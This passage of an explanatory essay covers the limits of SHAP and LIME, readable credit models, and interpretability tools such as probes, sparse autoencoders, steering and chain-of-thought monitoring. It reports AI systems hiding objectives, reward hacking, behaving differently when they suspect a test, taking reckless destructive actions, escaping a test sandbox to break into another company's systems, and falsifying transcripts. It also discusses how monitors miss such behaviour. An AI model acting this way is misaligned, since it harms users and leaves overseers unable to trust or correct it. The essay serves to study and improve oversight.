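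Choosing a better method might not be enough. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared tree-based and linear models that made identical predictions, and both SHAP and LIME gave systematically different attributions for the two types. A bank that replaced one type of model with the other could therefore give a customer new reasons for the same refusal. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If salary and monthly bank deposits carry nearly the same information, one good model may rely on salary and another on deposits, so a faithful ranking will change from one model to the other.

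Some researchers have tried to make the explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control while they train the model. This would leave a lender with fewer conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### What a share does not reveal

An input can have a positive share even when increasing it would lower the score, so it is unsafe to read a positive share as a sign that more of the input would raise the score, as people often do. In an invented example, model A adds 2 points for every 1,000 of income above 30,000. Model B adds 5 points per 1,000 between 30,000 and 32,000, then subtracts 1 point for every 1,000 after that. With a baseline income of 30,000, an applicant who earns 34,000 gets an income share of +8 from both models. A raise would improve her score under model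 A and lower it under model B.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning that the shares add up to the difference from the baseline, and linear, meaning that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP is both. So is integrated gradients, a similar method for neural networks. Suppose someone uses the shares to judge whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. Call the success rate on models where it rises r, and the success rate on models where it falls s, each for the least favorable model. Then

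r + s ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so no way of reading the shares has a better guarantee than the coin.

The theorem holds only if the possible models are flexible enough to bend the way model B does, and neural networks are. The baseline must also include values outside the range the question is about, and the person must know nothing more about the model that would narrow down the possibilities. If she knows the model is linear, the problem disappears, because a share of +8 for an income 4 thousand above the baseline can only mean 2 points per thousand.

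A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval, and tested whether the shares could be used to tell which way to change an input. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behavior near the case sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images.

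The experiments used a simple rule that treated a high enough share as a sign that raising the input would help. A sensible applicant wouldn't reason like that. If she learned that her income had a share of −12 because she earned less than the baseline, she wouldn't conclude that she should earn even less. The results are therefore strong evidence against treating shares as advice, but weaker evidence that shares are useless for other purposes.

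How well a method works depends on the question people use it to answer. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten methods from 1 to 5 based on published research. SHAP got a 5 both for naming only inputs that matter and for not leaving any out, while LIME got a 2 on both. These ratings are expert judgments that only rank the methods against one another. A bank that chose SHAP for its high rating could still mislead customers who used the share of the score it assigns to each input to decide what to change.

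Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs to find out. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to check, for each of ten inputs, whether a 5% change moves the output by more than 1%. The check catches over 90% of such cases and raises no false alarms. It assumes that the output never changes faster than a set rate, so it could miss something like the sudden penalty at a debt ratio of 40. For a small scoring model, 20,000 runs take very little computing, but an applicant can't do them without access to the model.

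All this assumes that the lender is honest. Research that Krishna and colleagues cite shows that people can manipulate LIME and SHAP explanations, for example to make an unfair model look fair.

### Whether the decision was wrong

An applicant who thinks the lender has misjudged her wants evidence that would get the decision reversed, not advice on how to change. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) conclude that counterfactuals don't provide this evidence, though Wachter and colleagues hoped they would. The paper reaches the same conclusion about LIME and about Anchors, a method that looks for a few facts that are enough to determine the decision.

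Suppose two applicants each earn $45,000 and have missed one payment. The lender approves the first, who has a debt ratio of 40 and scores 580, and refuses the second, who has a ratio of 41 and scores 559. If people this similar deserve the same answer, one of the decisions must be wrong, but it could just as well be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a clash between an explanation and a sound intuition shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant. Nearly every model makes such errors, so the clash is a poor argument for reversing this particular refusal.

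Their proofs don't cover Shapley values. They mention one variant in a footnote and consider it weaker still, because it relies heavily on the model's output for cases far from the applicant. They expect their conclusion to hold for other explanation methods, but haven't proved it.

They propose three kinds of evidence that should count. The simplest is evidence that the data is wrong. If the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name, the applicant's correct score is 593 and she should get the loan. Explanations can help, since the counterfactual about the missed payment points to an entry worth checking. To find such errors, people would need to see the data the lender used about them and try a limited number of alternative inputs.

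The applicant could also bring facts that were not among the model's inputs. A student accused of cheating because of a software result might produce earlier drafts of the essay, and a borrower might show that her payment was late because her employer paid her late. The lender has no formula for such facts, so a person has to judge them.

Disagreement among equally good models can also be a reason to doubt a decision. Developers make arbitrary choices during training, such as which random numbers to start from, and different choices produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individual people. Suppose 30 of 100 such models would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse her. If she deserves approval on her data, 70 are wrong about her, and if she doesn't, 30 are. A model picked at random from the 100 therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.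 This argument works only if her data is correct and the lender has no good reason to think its own model is better than the rest.

Providing all this would cost lenders money, because they would have to train many models instead of one and answer applicants who send in extra documents. It could also reveal how their model works. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that without such evidence the right to contest a decision is close to meaningless, and that a lender who can't provide it perhaps shouldn't automate the decision.

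### Using a model that people can read

The lender could avoid much of this trouble by using a model like the invented one and showing people the formula. The 20-point penalty would appear as a separate line, and nobody would have to choose a baseline or split the penalty between two inputs. A critic could also challenge the penalty itself, which affects every applicant with a missed payment and high debts.

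Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can understand directly instead of explaining opaque models afterward. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Rudin thinks no explanation of an opaque model can be completely faithful. If an explanation is right about the model 90% of the time, a user who can't tell which 10% is wrong has little reason to trust any of it.

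Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of data whose columns mean something, such as income or age. The best-known example is a model that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three prior offenses. On data from Broward County, Florida, it made about as many errors of each kind as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If 1% of the entries on COMPAS forms have typing errors, more than half of all forms contain at least one.

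The comparison with COMPAS shows that courts got no extra accuracy from a secret and complicated score. It doesn't show how a readable model compares with a neural network, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would be readable if the company published it. Rudin's work on failures in New York City's electrical grid is more relevant. The algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions considerably.

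Newer comparisons mostly support Rudin on this kind of data. Many of them use the Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model like the 2015 pneumonia model. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), it ranked first among readable models on a large collection of datasets where the task was to predict a number. It also beat XGBoost, a popular opaque method that combines many decision trees, but some other opaque models did better. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets but included no opaque ones. Explainable Boosting Machines were among the best at predicting numbers. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay, no method was consistently ahead, so a lender would have to try several.

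Losing even one percentage point of accuracy adds 100 errors over 10,000 decisions. A reviewer who catches 40% of them leaves about 60, which is more than the 50 that better explanations prevented in the earlier calculation. A readable model that was this much less accurate would have to make up the difference by letting people find and repair faults. The asthma case suggests that it can, but a lender should measure whether it does.

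Readable models also take more work to build. Rudin describes one approach, in which the developer looks for the set of rules that minimizes

(share of training cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, the model gets another rule only if that rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best set of rules is a hard computational problem, although Rudin's group solved it for the Broward County data in under a minute. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that methods that search for small models this way took significantly longer to train.

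The curves in additive models can also be too jagged for an expert to compare with what is known about the subject, as Koike points out in *BAM* (2026). Koike's alternative allows only simple, smooth shapes. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those that also include pairs of inputs. Its accuracy still depended on how many shapes the model contained, and someone has to inspect each one.

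### Where readable models fall short

Additive models do worse when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). They use a curve for each input and a map for each pair, so they can't capture a pattern that involves fifty inputs at once. Such patterns are common in images and language. A single pixel means almost nothing without the pixels around it, and the meaning of a word can depend on a sentence three pages earlier. Training data is also plentiful in these areas, which favors deep neural networks.

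Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. One example is a model that reaches its output by comparing new cases with earlier ones. This makes part of the process readable, but not the whole network. For language, nobody has a readable formula that can do what a chatbot does.

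The post hoc methods are also least reliable here. When Krishna and colleagues applied six of them to a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both worked with large patches of the image. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which rate every pixel separately, produced practically unrelated rankings, with a correlation of 0.001.

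## Reading the inside of a large neural model

SHAP and LIME change a model's inputs and record how its outputs change. Someone who has the model's parameters can also examine the numbers it computes between input and output, called activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from these numbers how a network produces its answers.

A developer can easily save all of a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it processes text, but finding out what they mean is hard. Qwen 2.5 7B, the small language model that missed so many hazardous patient cases, has 28 layers, and each layer produces 3,584 activations for every word or part of a word. A patient message of 200 such pieces yields about 20 million activations.

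### Why single neurons rarely have one meaning

Researchers first tried reading neurons one at a time, which sometimes worked in image models. Amodei describes a neuron that detects cars by combining signals from wheel detectors below it with other visual signals. In language models, his company found a few neurons that were similarly easy to interpret, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas.

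The explanation is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept a combination of neurons instead of a neuron of its own. Here is an invented network that fits three concepts into two neurons:

| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 1 | 0 |
| Allergy | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Pregnancy | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If a text contains several concepts, its two activations are the sum of those concepts' rows. To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that concept's row, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. A text about surgery gives activations of 1 and 0, so the check for surgery returns 1 and the other two return zero. A text about surgery and allergy gives 0.5 and 0.87, and both checks return about 0.5, which is weaker but still usable. A text about all three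 concepts gives two zeros, so the network can't detect any of them. Superposition therefore works best when most concepts are absent from most texts, which is true of language.

Readers can learn little from neuron 1 alone. A value of −0.5 could mean allergy or pregnancy, and 0.5 could mean a faint mention of surgery or a strong mention of surgery together with an allergy. The meaning is in the combination of neuron values, which researchers call a direction because each row of the table can be drawn as an arrow. Most current tools look for these directions.

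### Probes

A probe checks for a single, known piece of information. The developer collects texts, labels each one (hazardous or harmless, for example), runs them through the model and saves the activations from one layer. Then the developer fits a logistic regression to predict the label, as in the credit score, with the activations h₁ to hₙ in place of late payments and debt ratios:

z = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

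Training finds the weights w and the constant b. The weights have no readable meaning, but the output, a probability of hazard, does.

A probe doesn't change the model. It can trigger an alarm, and it takes so little compute that a developer can leave it on all the time. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes". *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK's AI Security Institute, says that developers are starting to use probes in some products. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when an agent is cheating on its task to get a higher score. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

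Probes can also find meaningless patterns. With 3,584 weights and only 400 cases, a probe can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones. Researchers therefore test it on cases it was not trained on, and they train a second probe on shuffled labels to see what score chance would produce. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that must decide whether to intervene or abstain, probes for the type of situation scored about 0.29 with shuffled labels, so a probe trained on the real labels has to beat that figure.

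A subtler problem is that a probe can detect information without showing whether the model uses it. In the same paper, probes could identify the type of situation as soon as the model had read the description, before it had written any reasoning. The researchers attribute this mainly to the model having taken in the text. A word count might have worked as well, so they compared their probes for the model's decision with a baseline that used only the text. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its behavior changes too.

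### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder searches for directions without labels. It is a small second network that learns to break each set of activations h into a few parts and then rebuild it:

features: f = max(0, Wh + b)

reconstruction: ĥ = Df + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimize

|h − ĥ|² + λ × (sum of the features)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second, weighted by λ, penalizes using many features at once. Given enough examples from the network with three concepts, an autoencoder with three features should recover the three rows of the table. A person, or more often another AI model, then reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly and labels the feature.

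Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, including one for hedging or hesitating and one for music that expresses discontent. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be 3% of them at most. The label given to a feature can also be wrong. One way to test a label is to amplify the feature and see whether the model's output changes to match. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

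The usefulness of the features is less clear. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including attempts to trick the model that were unlike the training examples. An ordinary probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar requests. A single autoencoder feature did much worse. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones, which matter most for security. The team then gave this research lower priority. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites a separate evaluation in which autoencoder features did not consistently beat simple methods.

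These comparisons favor probes, because the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect and had labeled examples of it. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model can't train a probe for it but can look through a list of features.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that puts activations directly into words. The method trains two copies of a language model together. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward a true description, so a fluent sentence could still be a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with independent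 methods.

### Attribution graphs

Features show which concepts are active, but not how they lead to an answer. An attribution graph traces the steps to the answer for one prompt. To build one, researchers replace parts of the network with a more readable substitute made of features, run the prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They then discard the weak connections and group the remaining features by meaning.

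Amodei gives the example of asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". A model could instead have memorized the answer without representing Texas, so the graph is a testable claim about how the model reaches its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that the answer changed to Sacramento when researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones. This is strong evidence for the graph because it correctly predicted a specific new answer.

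Most prompts don't give such clean results. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured only part of the computation, and a person needed hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. If a law required a graph for every decision, a developer with these tools would be unable to provide a satisfying one in about three cases out of four.

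A graph also covers only the prompt it was made for. The one for Dallas does not show that the model answers questions about Chicago the same way. Amodei calls groups of connected features "circuits" and expected a single model to contain millions of them. Anthropic was working on automating the search for them in 2025.

### Steering

In the simplest form of steering, the developer adds a direction v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations while the model runs:

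new activations = h + αv

The direction can come from a probe, an autoencoder feature, or the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts, such as polite and rude ones. Steering needs no retraining, takes effect immediately and stops when the developer removes the addition. It has no effect if α is too small and turns the text into nonsense if α is too large.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with simpler ways of changing a model's behavior. The goal was to get two small Gemma models to include particular concepts in their answers. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: containing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them made the score zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and further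 training came second. Steering with sparse autoencoders was not competitive.

A company that wants a more polite chatbot should therefore probably just tell it to be polite. But written instructions don't suit every purpose. For example, models sometimes behave differently when something suggests they are being tested, and telling them to ignore that possibility would draw attention to it. Steering can weaken the model's internal signal that it is being tested, without mentioning a test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) points to Anthropic's work on this problem in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

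### The clinical study and its 53-point gap

The main result of the patient-case study by Basu and colleagues is a gap of 53 percentage points between the information in Qwen's activations and in its answers. The probe of the activations scored 98.2%, while the answers flagged 45.1% of the hazards.

But these percentages measure different things. The 98.2% is an AUC, which reflects performance on both hazardous and harmless cases, while the 45.1% is only the share of hazards that Qwen flagged. Qwen was also right on 84.4% of harmless cases. For yes-or-no answers, the AUC is the average of these two shares, so Qwen's is about 65% and the gap in AUC is about 33 points.

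Some of that gap may come from the researchers' keyword search of Qwen's answers, which could miss advice phrased in the third person, such as telling staff to contact the patient's doctor. With a better search, the share of hazards flagged rose from 45% to 73%.

The probe's score may also overstate how well it detects hazards. A doctor wrote 200 of the cases for the study, and the other 200 were real messages from patients. The invented cases include 132 of the 144 hazards, while the real messages include 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A classifier that could only tell invented cases from real messages would have an AUC of about 0.83. The probe did much better than that, so it probably detected something medical as well, but the pooled score doesn't show how much.

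The attempts at correction don't depend on the size of the gap. In Qwen, the researchers first increased 20 autoencoder features associated with hazards. They also computed the difference between the average activations for hazards that Qwen had caught and hazards it had missed, and added this direction at one of two neighboring layers. For comparison, they added random directions:

| Change to Qwen's activations | Misses corrected (of 79) | Correct detections lost (of 65) |
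|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 0 | 0 |
| Caught-minus-missed direction, layer 22, strength 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Same, strength 5 | 16 | 5 |
| Caught-minus-missed direction, layer 23, strength 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Same, strength 10 | 19 | 4 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 | 9 |

At low strength, the chosen directions did no better than random ones. At high strength they had a real effect, although the researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10. The counts also cover only hazardous cases. If high strength also made Qwen flag more of the 256 harmless cases, as one might expect, some of the benefit would disappear.

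The autoencoder's two zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because a better autoencoder might have done more. No ready-made one existed for Qwen, so the researchers trained their own on 62,662 sets of activations from the same 400 cases, fewer than four sets per feature. On average, 1,455 features were active at once, although the method is supposed to use only a few. Basu and colleagues suggest another explanation for the zeros, that later layers made up for a change in a single layer.

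The second model, Steerling-8B, has medical concepts that can be adjusted. The researchers got their best result with the hazard concepts by switching them off, which makes no medical sense. Almost all the concept values were close to zero, so the model's output apparently depended mostly on other parts of the model, which would explain why adjusting random concepts worked just as well. A regulator shown the list of concepts might reasonably have assumed that editing it would control the model.

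### The search for a hidden objective

Auditors often don't know in advance what is wrong with a model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could find out. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the software that scores answers during training. The model had learned, for example, that this software favored recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then looked for the problem without knowing what it was.

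Three teams had the model's parameters and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find it. Amodei writes that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively.

This supports giving auditors more access than a chat window provides. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which contained documents describing the flaws the model had learned to exploit. The audit also covered a single model with a planted problem, and the teams knew there was something to find. An inspector of a commercial model wouldn't know whether there was a problem, and might stop too early or keep looking until some harmless oddity seems sinister.

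Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since addressed the question about training data. They had AI agents investigate a misaligned model from start to finish. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations did better than agents using other methods, and could succeed even without the training data. Researchers had planted the problem in this model too.

### Internal evidence in system cards

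Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and test results. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, has a chapter on internal activations, part of which covers the period of training in which the model practiced tasks and received rewards. *Section 4b*, a summary of the card, says software monitored autoencoder features linked to deception, cheating and distress. The software regularly sampled transcripts, flagged those in which a feature's activation was in its top 1%, grouped them, and filtered them for worrying behavior. Even a perfectly behaved model has a top 1%, so staff can use the flags to decide where to look, but not to count misconduct. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of summaries, says the features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

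Internal evidence also shows when a model's good behavior in a test might not carry over to real use. Another of these summaries, *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral tests, the activations suggested that Mythos Preview was treating the situation as a possible test. The model mentioned this clearly in its written reasoning only in certain cases, mainly extreme scenarios. Anthropic found similar unspoken signs in Claude Opus 4.6 by turning activations into words.

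The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals indicated that it represented these actions as transgressions while it took them. If that is right, telling the model more clearly that such actions are forbidden may not help much, and the developer should look at what its training rewards. An outsider who saw only the actions could not tell whether the model had misunderstood a rule or disregarded it.

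There is little sign that findings about a model's internals have decided whether it was released. In two cases at Anthropic, the decisive evidence was what models could do or had done. The company withheld Mythos Preview from public release because attackers could have used it to find security holes in nearly all the world's software, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos*. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

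Orgad and colleagues list a 2025 safety audit of Claude, in which Anthropic analyzed activations, as one of the better-tested practical uses of interpretability. The 2026 findings may well have changed decisions about what to investigate or retrain, but the public can't easily check. Anthropic chose the methods, examined its own models and wrote the reports, and nobody can repeat the analysis without the parameters. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) accepts that internal evidence is useful but argues that it should not decide whether a system may be used.

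### Whether interpretability can be relied on

In April 2025, Amodei said he wanted these methods to work like an MRI scan for AI models, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was more cautious about very advanced AI, for which he would "bet strongly" on reliable diagnosis within five to ten years. He worried that powerful AI would arrive first.

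Nanda argued soon afterward that interpretability would probably not become reliable enough to find deception in highly advanced AI. He had once thought it the only realistic way to do so, because an AI system can say anything its overseers want to hear, but faking its internal computation would be much harder. He came to think that this argument held interpretability to a lower standard than behavioral tests. Autoencoders miss concepts, labels can be wrong, and researchers have no known correct answers to check a reading against. A model may also contain many half-learned habits that don't fit a neat description. And a capable enough system might learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it.

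Nanda still supported interpretability research and recommended combining it with other safeguards, since a mediocre method is worth having if it fails on different cases from the rest. Suppose a monitor of the model's behavior misses 20% of dangerous actions and a probe also misses 20%. If their failures are unrelated, only 4% get past both, but if they fail on the same actions, 20% still do. A developer who reports only each monitor's own success rate leaves out the most important number, the share of dangerous actions that both miss. Nanda was also unsure about the distant future, because large numbers of AI systems doing research might find methods that people haven't.

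Both laboratories have since moved toward his position. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes how the DeepMind team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems with measurable results. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how networks work, but now gives more attention to research that could affect safety within 18 months, such as catching misbehavior that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning and tracing the causes of incidents.

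The reasons for Anthropic's change partly support Amodei. Lindsey reports that newer models can do more of their work without writing it down, so overseers may soon learn less from reading their text. This makes methods for reading a model's internals more urgent, whether or not they are ready.

Methods that read a model's internals do not seem to be ready. In May 2026, Taylor and colleagues called them a promising backstop, but not mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Probes were entering use, while more advanced methods were still experimental. In early December, AISI wrote that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques remain poorly understood. Interpretability has found some real problems in large models, but the evidence at the end of 2026 falls well short of showing that it can reliably find most of them.

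### What remains out of reach

Nobody can give a complete account of how a large language model works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long paper by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and other organizations, covers the unsolved questions. Two of the leading teams have since stopped treating a complete account as their main aim. A rule that required a complete account would in effect ban these models.

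Proof that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is also unavailable. A search that finds nothing lowers the probability, and by how much depends on how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose, before an audit, there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. The audit catches 75% of hidden objectives and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the remaining chance is

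(0.10 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90) ≈ 2.7%

That is a worthwhile reduction, but 2.7% may be far too high for a system that could do enormous damage. The 75% is also the hardest number to obtain. Researchers can measure how often auditors find problems that other researchers planted, but problems that arose on their own during training could be harder to find.

Long runs by AI agents contain too much material for current methods of reading a model's internals. An attribution graph can take hours of work for a few dozen words, and an agent may produce thousands of words while it runs programs and reads files. The DeepMind team wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, agents and long reasoning.

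An incident in July 2026 had all of these features. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR's 91-page report does not contain the words "activation" or "interpretability".

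Investigators can recreate a model's activations by running the same text through the same model. METR could not do this because it had no access to the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that the company's own researchers had no access either. Access might not have been enough, since METR found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Running an altered transcript through the model would have produced activations for the altered text instead of the original.

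## Using the model's own written reasoning as an explanation

Anyone who knows the language can read a transcript, which is a big advantage over activations. Today's leading models write text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In it they split up the task, try out ideas and check results. An agent that is about to delete a file might first write that the disk is full and that the file looks like an old backup. This text could give the engineer the explanation they wanted without anyone having to build a tool, but only if the model deleted the file for the reason it wrote down.

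Developers first got models to write out their reasoning by asking them to think out loud, which also improved the answers. Training had rewarded these models for looking helpful and harmless, and that affects their written reasoning as much as anything else they write. Developers began to release reasoning models in 2024. In the purest version of their training, the developer rewards a correct final answer and ignores the chain of thought, which is the text the model writes before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and other organizations, points out that the chain of thought may therefore contain things that training has removed from the answers, such as an intention to cheat.

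### Why a hard task forces a model to write

Nearly all leading models are transformers. A transformer calculates each new word in a single pass through a fixed stack of layers, from bottom to top. A layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier words. Results from higher layers can reach lower ones only through the words the model writes, which go back in at the bottom for the whole stack to process.

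Suppose, as a simplification, that each layer can do one step of a calculation, and that a task takes 100 steps, each of which needs the result of the step before. Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers, so it could complete 28 steps before it had to produce a word. A longer prompt wouldn't help, because the model would process the extra words in parallel through the same 28 layers. But if the model wrote down its intermediate result, the text would serve as its working memory, and it could do another 28 steps on the next pass. Four passes would allow 112 steps, which is enough to finish the task.

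Korbak and colleagues conclude that a transformer has to do part of its reasoning in text when a task is hard enough, and that by default people can understand the text. The first claim follows from the design of the network. On easier tasks, a model can do without the text and may write it only because it tends to. The second claim describes a tendency that models learn from human writing, and further training could change it.

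Even on a hard task, the argument implies only that some of the reasoning will appear in the text. A model could write out a long calculation but omit its reason for doing it, since that reason might take very few steps to work out. Such omissions seem to happen, as when Claude Mythos Preview apparently treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its written reasoning.

### The hint experiments

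Researchers can check whether a chain of thought leaves out a cause by planting one. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record the answer, B for example. Then they ask again, with a hint in the prompt that points to C, such as a remark that a professor favors C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably made the difference, and the researchers read the chain of thought to see whether it mentions the hint. Over many questions, they calculate

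disclosure rate = (switches to the hinted answer in which the text credits the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

In an invented example, a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of 1,000 questions, and its written reasoning cites the hint as a reason in 60 of those cases, a disclosure rate of 30%. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some switches would have happened anyway. If 20 answers switch to the hinted one when researchers repeat the questions without a hint, the hint caused only about 180 switches, and the rate is closer to 33%. In the cases where the reasoning doesn't cite the hint, a reader sees a sensible argument for the hinted answer and can't tell that the model would have argued for a different answer without the hint.

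Turpin and colleagues published early experiments along these lines in 2023, before there were reasoning models, and Chen and colleagues followed in 2025. Korbak and colleagues cite both as evidence that a chain of thought is an incomplete account of how a model reached its answer. They also point out that these tests mostly use simple questions and don't separate what a model has to write from what it tends to write. Following a hint takes hardly any reasoning, so the model doesn't need to write it down. A low disclosure rate is therefore poor evidence that a model could plan a long cyberattack without leaving traces in its text.

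The hint experiments are much better evidence about decisions on individuals. Suppose a lender uses a language model to judge loan applications, and the model is less favorable to applicants from one district. Taking the district into account needs no more working memory than following a hint. The chain of thought might reasonably discuss an applicant's debts and missed payment but never mention where she lives. If she were given this text as the reason she was refused, she would have little reason to trust it. The lender could find out more by using the researchers' method of changing the district, running the application again several times, and seeing whether the decision changes.

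In another test, researchers change a step in the chain of thought, let the model continue from there, and see whether the final answer changes. If it rarely does, the model may have reached the answer without relying on the written reasoning. This test can detect text that didn't affect the answer, but a model can depend on every word of its text and still leave out something else that mattered.

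### What overseers gain from reading it

A model's written reasoning can be very useful for stopping an agent even when it is incomplete, because the monitor needs a warning sign. Korbak and colleagues report that when models exploit a flaw in their training tasks or follow malicious instructions on a website, their reasoning often includes plain statements such as "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The bank transfer alone might look normal. Reading the reasoning has also helped developers notice faulty tests, for example when a model failed because of a bug in the test software or recognized that it was being evaluated.

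OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Monitoring also worked better when models reasoned for longer. The company judged most leading reasoning models of late 2025 to be fairly but not perfectly monitorable.

A monitor that often raises false alarms can still be useful, because the software can discard a suspicious action and have the agent try again, which does little harm if the suspicion was unfounded. But incriminating text is much stronger evidence than innocent text. If a model writes that it is going to sabotage a program, the overseer has good reason to step in. If it writes nothing of the kind, it may be harmless or may not have needed to write the plan down. Korbak and colleagues warn that monitoring could create a false sense of safety for tasks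 where models don't need to write out their reasoning.

### How training and design can spoil the text

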